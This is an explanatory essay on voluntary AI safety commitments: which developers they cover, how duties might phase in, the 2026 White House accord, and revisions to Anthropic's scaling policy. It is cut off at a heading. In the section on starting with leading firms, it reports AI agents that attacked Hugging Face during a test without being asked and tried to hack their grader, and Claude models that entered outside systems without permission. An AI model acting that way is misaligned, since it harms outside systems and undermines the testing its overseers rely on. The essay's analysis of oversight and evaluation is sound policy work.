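# Which developers voluntary AI safety commitments should cover, and how obligations should phase in

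## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and who has signed them

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise, not required by law, to follow stated safety practices. The company may promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to guard it against theft, or to let outsiders examine it. Since July 2023, governments have gathered such promises into a series of shared codes that companies can sign. The codes differ in whom they cover. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, twenty have signed the commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul in 2024, and any provider of a general-purpose model may sign the European Union's 2025 code. People disagree about which of these approaches to follow and when companies not covered at first should take on the same duties.

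Most of the codes concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train such models. Smaller developers also train or substantially modify general-purpose models, but with far less money, staff or computing power. One common measure of the gap is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People who modify a downloaded model may not have signed any commitment, so deciding whom the commitments should cover is harder than listing companies.

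### How a commitment differs from a law and from a safety framework

Unlike laws, voluntary commitments apply only to the companies that accept them, and a company that breaks one usually risks embarrassment rather than punishment by a regulator or court. At the first AI safety summit, in Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Six months later, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* repeated a Politico report that three of the four had yet to provide that access. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, had questioned in 2023 how much force such promises would have without legislation behind them.

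Voluntary commitments can precede regulation. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The 2026 accord is not legally enforceable either, but its text allows for governments to write the measures into law later, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

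The EU's code is the voluntary commitment closest to a statute. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, already places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Providers that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

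A voluntary commitment also differs from a safety framework. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a published document in which a company explains how it tests for severe risks and what it will do at given risk levels. The company writes its own framework and can revise it alone, whereas a shared commitment is a promise to governments and the public in wording that other companies have also accepted. Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework.

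### Why a company would sign

The UK government's press release for the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes some of the companies' reasons for signing. These statements are informative, although no company would give an unflattering motive in a government press release. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said that the commitments would promote wider use of safety practices like the Preparedness Framework. A company that already pays for testing has an interest in that. If it delays a product to test it and its rivals do not, the rivals can free-ride, gaining from its restraint without holding back themselves. A shared promise reduces that advantage, at least among the companies that make and keep it.

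Signing alongside better-known companies may also matter to a less prominent developer. Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, said she was delighted to join "the other global AI players" in Seoul.

Companies may also sign with future regulation in mind. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said that the Seoul commitments helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation. A company could also hope that a promise will make regulation look unnecessary, and Ee and O'Brien left open whether the White House commitments would help or hinder regulation. The EU's code offers a more concrete incentive, since the European Commission says signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways.

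### The main codes

The table lists the main codes by date. "Coverage rule" means the test used to decide which companies or models the obligations apply to.

| Code | Date | Signatories | Coverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023, with additions in September 2023 and July 2024 | 7 companies, then 15, then 16; mostly American | Companies that reached agreement with the White House; model-specific duties only for new, more powerful models |
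| Canada's code of conduct on generative AI | September 2023 | Open list, mostly Canadian companies and organisations | Developers and managers of advanced generative AI |
| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | October 2023 | No list of signatories at launch | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies from four regions, later 20 | Signatories' frontier models only |
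| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter | Any provider of a general-purpose model; safety chapter for the most advanced models only |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | February 2026 | At least 11 organisations, among them four Indian developers | Leading AI companies and Indian developers; usage data and language testing |
| White House accord | September 2026 | 6 American companies | Companies developing and deploying frontier models |
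| Paris Call for AI safety and security | November 2026 | 10 companies, 6 governments, 4 civil society bodies; still open | Every actor according to its role; mainly frontier models |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House commitments, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. These additions broadened a list that had been largely model developers to include a design software company, Adobe, and a chipmaker, Nvidia.

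The February 2026 summit in India produced another set of commitments. Fortune (2026) called them a pair of safety commitments, but they have little to do with severe risk. In Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said they involve better understanding how people use AI, to inform policy on matters such as jobs, and evaluations across languages and contexts. TIME noted that the text made no overt mention of earlier summits' work on AI risks. The signatories are a wide mix of large and small companies. Those named in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, alongside the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

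The Paris Call, which France announced on 9 November 2026, returns to safety. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promised to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, build ways to shut those systems down, and strengthen internal oversight. The signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but also Synthesia, which makes AI video, and Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*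 reports that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

The firms counted as "leading" vary from list to list. Of the large developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic appear on all six lists, from the White House (2023 and 2026), Seoul, Brussels, New Delhi and Paris. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but didn't sign the accord, while Nvidia, better known for its chips than its models, did. Meta is missing from the Brussels and Paris lists. Almost no Chinese developers appear on the lists after Seoul.

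### What the Seoul signatories promised

The Seoul commitments have the widest geographical spread of any code with a fixed list of safety promises and named companies. The sixteen original signatories, on 21 May 2024, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government added further organisations to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), in "The World and Japan" Database, is a separate and broader statement from the same summit by technology companies on safety, innovation and inclusivity.

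The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Five paragraphs deal with managing risk. Each signatory will:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it;
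3. explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing its unreleased parameters;
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all;
5. keep investing in its ability to do these things.

The sixth paragraph, on internal accountability, says each company must assign roles and resources to the work. Under the last two, on openness, signatories will publish how they carry out the commitments and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking them. Besides the eight paragraphs, the signatories endorsed a list of current good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and labels for AI-generated sound and images.

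The company decides much of this itself. It sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. It may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. It may also withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Two signatories could therefore both honour the text with very different frameworks. The promise not to deploy is the strongest in the document. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio singled it out for praise in the UK government's press release, but added that regulation would have to accompany it.

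### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Saying that a code "covers twenty companies" can give a misleading idea of its reach, because coverage involves three separate choices.

Which companies a voluntary code covers depends on whom the organisers approach and who accepts. Organisers cannot use a coverage rule to bring in a company that declines. The Paris Call is open to new signatories, but neither Google nor Meta has joined so far.

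Commitments also differ in which of a signatory's models and activities they cover. Where the White House commitments of July 2023 concerned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than the industry's existing frontier, so a company well behind that frontier could have signed without owing anything for its next model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* records that when eight more companies joined in September, the White House instead compared new models with the most advanced model the company itself had produced. This test covered a smaller company's next advance even if larger rivals had passed that point long before. In Seoul, the governments and companies returned to an industry-wide test. Their text covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", but it does not specify how to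 measure a match. Commitments can also leave out some activities. As Ee and O'Brien noticed, the 2023 promise to mark AI-generated content covered sound and images but apparently not text.

The commitments differ in when their duties begin. All the Seoul signatories, including Samsung Electronics and the start-up Inflection AI, were due to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France. The July 2023 commitments set no such date for their model-specific duties, which began only when a sufficiently powerful model arrived. The 2026 accord set few dates, and its signatories agreed on deadlines for some of its controls only in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

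Codes can combine these choices in almost any way. A code might admit every developer but apply its strictest duties to only a few models, or admit only large companies and cover everything they release. There are three broad positions on how to make these choices.

One proposal is for governments to agree commitments first with the few companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Other developers would stay outside for now, with no fixed date for joining.

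Supporters of covering every developer from the start would ask all companies that train or substantially modify a general-purpose model, whatever their size, to take on the same basic promises at the same time.

Supporters of staged extension would also begin with the leading firms, but would decide in advance how the obligations extend to smaller developers. Each later group would take on its obligations at a stated date, size or capability level.

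## The case for starting with a few leading firms

Supporters of starting small point out that new dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, tend to emerge first in the most capable models, which very few companies train. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto argued that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate progress at the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, commitments from a handful of companies would immediately cover most of the newest risk.

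The incidents of 2026 fit this picture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face during a test without being asked to, and also tried to hack the software that was grading them. Anthropic has reported four cases of its own Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it includes only companies that test for such behaviour and disclose what they find. A small developer that runs no such tests has nothing to disclose. Open-weight models from other developers may also spread similar abilities later.

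Cost is another reason to begin with the leading firms. Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists, who charge a small developer nearly as much as a large one. A test that is a negligible expense for Google might be a serious one for a start-up with thirty employees. The companies whose leaders met President Trump in September 2026 can afford to hire auditors, since they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

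A small group should also find it easier to agree. The obstacle is free-riding, which Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes as a prisoner's dilemma, because all the companies would gain from shared restraint but each is tempted to cut corners. Six chief executives can meet and settle terms in person. Each company then has only five rivals to watch, and because they compete for the same staff and customers, each has some reason to notice when another breaks its commitments.

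Finally, a few firms can try out a practice before anyone imposes it on the rest. Writing from the Paris summit in February 2025, Wildeford argued that lawmakers need evidence that a rule will work and won't backfire. He cited America's environmental review law as a warning, since a full review can take more than four or five years and the law has delayed clean energy projects that environmentalists want. If six rich companies try out a badly designed audit, they waste some money and others learn from it, but requiring a hundred companies to adopt it at once may put some of them out of business.

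A successful practice can also spread without a law. Wildeford noted that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent, so leading firms' practices could become the standard even for developers that signed no commitments. But he had doubts about relying on this gradual process, because airlines had decades to turn voluntary standards into law, while AI may advance too quickly for that, and its first serious failure might be one that nobody can learn from.

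### The White House accord of September 2026

The fullest trial of this approach so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it on 29 September 2026, the same day he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

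The accord came together quickly. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*, traces its origins using reports by Semafor and Politico. The idea arose when Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

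Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. It begins from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is then to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems or gaining access in ways nobody intended.
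2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They still have much to settle, because the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. It also sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves.

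Several guests at the lunch did not sign. The Hindustan Times named Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir. The absence of Amazon and Microsoft matters most, since both had signed the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Zuckerberg nevertheless welcomed the accord as a commitment by the leaders of "every major American lab", in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced. That description is accurate only if Amazon and Microsoft don't count as major labs.

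The companies signed the accord without a timetable, then agreed on one at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The White House gave no deadline for an auditor's first report or for publishing one, so a company could meet every deadline before an outside auditor had finished examining any of its models.

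The same six companies attended the December meeting, with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place. That suggests no other company had joined in the accord's first nine weeks. Zuckerberg had told reporters in September that the accord was "a start" that the whole industry could join. The accord's text contains no date or procedure for adding other companies.

### Amodei's steps from one company to the world

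Seventeen days before the accord, Amodei had proposed a more ambitious sequence. He gave two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. The first was that AI, he wrote, had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He called this a worry, and it is not a forecast from a published model.

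His plan has three steps. A company can take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. In the second step, frontier AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

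Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in order, but the order makes sense. Companies have little reason to trust each other's promises to slow down unless someone can inspect their work, and he described the evaluators as the key to verifying any such promise. The plan widens from one company to an industry to the world, but none of the three steps, as he lists them, extends beyond frontier developers to smaller ones.

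Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, on 12 September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access, a pledge that covers only the first step. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither reply fully endorsed the plan.

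The first evaluators arrived within weeks. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems by 15 October. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the withheld material.

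Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Its task is to review only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report.

This arrangement supports the case for starting with a few firms. A non-profit that places six people inside one company could not easily do the same at fifty, and the two sides had to work out terms for redactions and secrecy that others can now copy. The third layer of the White House accord is a looser version of the same idea. A company can satisfy it by hiring an auditor to assess its controls, without giving anyone a desk or permanent access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November follow-up (2026), described the accord as advocating "similar steps"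 across the industry, which seems to overstate the similarity.

The later steps have gone more slowly. Alberto reported that Trump rejected a slowdown and said that whoever wins AI wins. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

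In the follow-up essay, Amodei also explained how he expects one company's conduct to change that of others, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices won them over. Once a few candidates have done so, he wrote, other companies become much more interested in those practices. He thinks the effect is strongest when the company setting the example is in the lead, which, if true, is a further reason to start with leading firms. However, his evidence is his own experience of recruitment at Anthropic, the company he runs.

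The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, which speeds up the race it wants to slow. That might be worthwhile if the example were good enough, but he considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", and a race to the top would only bring other firms up to that standard.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps will be enough. His follow-up outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier in general. He presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards that framework.

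### Why a small agreement can hold together

A simple example shows why five companies might keep an agreement that ten could not reach. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that there are ten developers and that adopting a safety practice costs a developer 4.5. Each developer that complies produces a benefit of 1 for every developer, itself included, perhaps because fewer accidents mean less public anger at the whole industry. If *k* developers comply, each of them ends up with *k* − 4.5, and each of the others gets *k*.

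| Developers complying | Gain to each complier | Gain to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 33 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 55 |

A developer that complies alone loses 3.5, so without an agreement none of the ten complies and they all get nothing. If five of them sign an agreement that takes effect only when five have joined and lapses if fewer than five remain, each of the five gains 0.5. A signatory that left would end the agreement and lose that 0.5, so it stays. The other four would let the agreement lapse because each would lose 0.5 if they carried on without the fifth.

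An agreement that requires all ten developers to join gives each a much larger gain, 5.5, but a single refusal ends it. A company might refuse because it dislikes the terms or because its government won't let it sign. It might also gamble that the others will go ahead without it. If one developer stays out, the other nine would each still gain 4.5 by going ahead, so they have a strong reason to drop the requirement. A developer that expects this can hope to gain 9 by refusing instead of 5.5 by joining. A minimum of five gives developers less reason to gamble, and any five can meet it.

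Economists have studied this problem in treaties, which no world government can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett examined which agreements are stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The group of five meets both conditions, because an outsider's gain would fall from 5 to 1.5 if it joined. Barrett found that such agreements can keep many members mainly when cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting alone, and that only a few countries stay in when the possible gains are large.

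This arithmetic is a problem for the case for starting small. A few firms might reach and keep a bargain, but it would achieve only half of what all ten could have, and no other firm has a reason to join. The others would need an incentive from outside the example, such as customers who insist on audited models or the prospect of a law.

Real developers also differ from the ten in the table. If the most dangerous models come from the leading firms, their compliance brings more benefit than anyone else's, and five signatories would secure much more than half of the total benefit. But if outsiders use the time they save on testing to take customers, and each signatory loses a further 0.6 as a result, five signatories would each end up 0.1 worse off than with no agreement. It would then take six to make signing worthwhile.

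The White House accord, as reported, sets no minimum number of companies and doesn't make one company's duties depend on another's. If Meta stopped its audits, Google's promise to continue its own would still stand. This makes the accord less likely to collapse all at once, but it also removes the threat that keeps the five in the example from leaving.

### Whether the leaders write rules that suit themselves

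Companies that write their own rules may write heavy ones that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot, or light ones that change little of what they do. Critics have accused the leading AI firms of both.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's calls for regulation had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Alberto reported that after Amodei's September essay, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies". In August 2026 the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss how the government would regulate frontier models. Smaller American labs were unhappy that Washington was keeping the rulebook private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

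The accord itself looks more like a case of light rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two of the accord's six signatories shaped the draft, and each company picks its own auditor. KIOS observed that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

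Supporters can fairly answer the charge of heavy rules by pointing out that a voluntary accord among six companies imposes no obligations on a seventh. The danger comes later, if Congress copies the text into law and applies it to everyone. The excluded companies could object then, but they would be arguing against rules the largest firms already followed.

The charge that the rules are too light is harder to answer. The best reply is that outsiders can raise the standard after the signing. In October METR publicly proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced terms that gave METR the right to publish without its approval, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open. So an evaluator with a reputation to protect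 did win concessions. But METR was negotiating with a company that had already publicly promised to let evaluators in, and a signatory of the accord that preferred an easier auditor could hire one.

### Lists of names that go out of date

Any list of leading firms describes the industry at one moment. Of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the 2026 accord, but Amazon, Inflection AI and Microsoft did not. xAI signed it despite being absent from the White House lists of 2023 and 2024. Some details of the 2026 list were out of date within weeks. In mid-November, VOA referred to Jensen Huang as Nvidia's former chief executive. Nvidia still sent representatives to the December meeting, which suggests that the company regards the promise as its own rather than Huang's.

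Organisers can add companies later. The 2023 list grew to sixteen within about a year, with Apple among the additions, according to UPI's *White House announces new AI actions as Apple signs on* (2024). But those additions depended on the White House continuing to ask and on companies agreeing. A developer that reaches the frontier next year has no duty to sign, and the example of the ten developers suggests why it might prefer not to.

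A coverage rule based on company size avoids some of this trouble, while still regulating by company rather than by model. One advocate of mandatory audits would start with the ten to twelve largest developers, roughly those that spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development. He has in mind Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in China. This list would have included the two large American companies that declined to sign the accord, and it omits Nvidia. A new company would be covered once it spent enough, whether or not anyone invited it. The threshold is also high enough that start-ups would face no compliance costs, which partly addresses the concern about heavy rules.

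The proposal, however, argues that voluntary commitments are failing under competitive pressure and calls for a regulator that could block the release of a model that fails an independent audit. A company can avoid a voluntary code by not signing it, as Microsoft and Amazon could in September, but it cannot escape a spending threshold set in law. The proposal's reasoning for a narrow start still applies to a voluntary code. The largest developers set each new limit of capability, and outsiders can observe their spending well enough to know whom to include.

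He also wouldn't keep the list narrow for long. Capabilities can spread to smaller developers faster than a spending rule would detect, so he would extend coverage if a mid-sized developer showed a dangerous capability, if someone released a capable open-weight model, or if serious misuse came to light. These triggers make the proposal a form of staged extension.

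## The case for covering every developer from the start

An accord among six companies leaves every other developer free to release what it likes. Supporters of universal coverage think this defeats the purpose, because one careless company can cause a disaster that the others all worked to avoid. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest link, a comparison taken from cybersecurity, where one badly protected machine can let an intruder into a whole network. On this view, every company in the AI ecosystem should meet a minimum standard.

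### How far safety depends on the least careful developer

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a pure case of this problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). On a low-lying island, each citizen builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so raising any other dyke protects nobody.

Deliberate misuse of AI can require only one capable model that will answer. Someone who wants help making a nerve agent, for example, will look for the least guarded one. If five companies' models refuse and a sixth company's equally capable model complies, the five refusals do little more than delay that person.

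Accidents are different because each developer adds its own risk to the total. Suppose six leading firms each have a probability *p* of causing a serious accident in a given year, and forty smaller developers each have a probability *q*. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one serious accident that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶(1 − *q*)⁴⁰. The table uses invented values.

| | Each leading firm's risk is 1% | Each leading firm's risk is 0.1% |
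|---|---|---|
| Each smaller developer's risk is 1% | 37.0% | 33.5% |
| Each smaller developer's risk is 0.01% | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The argument for covering every developer from the start depends on how dangerous smaller developers' models are, which depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with the leaders. If each of the forty smaller developers is as dangerous as each of the six leaders, making the leaders ten times safer barely reduces the total danger. If each smaller developer is a hundred times safer than a leader, the same improvement removes most of the danger, and covering the other forty would add little.

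The weakest-link argument has another difficulty when the code is voluntary, because the least careful developer is probably also the least likely to sign. Brookings recognised this and named the lack of enforcement as the other basic flaw of voluntary codes. It proposed enforceable standards that industry would help write and government would oversee. One of its models was FINRA, which regulates parts of the American financial industry under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

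### Whether a promise can survive competition

Covering every developer might also make promises easier to keep, because fewer rivals could free-ride. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company slowed by safety work risks losing investors and customers. He says OpenAI responded to this pressure by cutting the time it spent on pre-release safety tests.

Anthropic's changes to its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, are the best test of this argument. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

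Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but declines to commit to them alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

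A promise to delay survives in an appendix, but it depends on what competitors are doing. The appendix covers three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
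| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

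Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors. Its table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is the situation that worries Anthropic, and the appendix requires no delay in it. The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company judges for itself which situation it is in, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but outsiders cannot hold it to that as they could to a promise to pause.

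People disagree about how much changed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise already had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They argue that the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones, but it now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

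Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the comments argued that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so plainly, and he called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

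The episode doesn't prove that firms that bind themselves lose ground. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others press on, "has not yet arisen". The change shows what one leading firm expects, and a firm that would like more freedom has a reason to expect it. Anthropic's announcement also gave reasons other than competition. It complained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards may also be out of reach for any company acting alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security for model parameters "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Getting commitments from every start-up would not solve these problems.

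Companies have done better at keeping less demanding promises. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with biological weapons, in May 2025 without waiting for other companies, and considered the burden reasonable. It also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. So a company can keep a moderately demanding promise alone, and others may copy it, but keeping a promise to stop work seems to depend much more on what rivals do. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new public risk reports.

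Anthropic's appendix concerns competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and in the same document Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. The episode therefore supports covering every company near the frontier, including those that declined the White House accord, much more than it supports covering a start-up with thirty employees.

### Whether risky work would move to exempt developers

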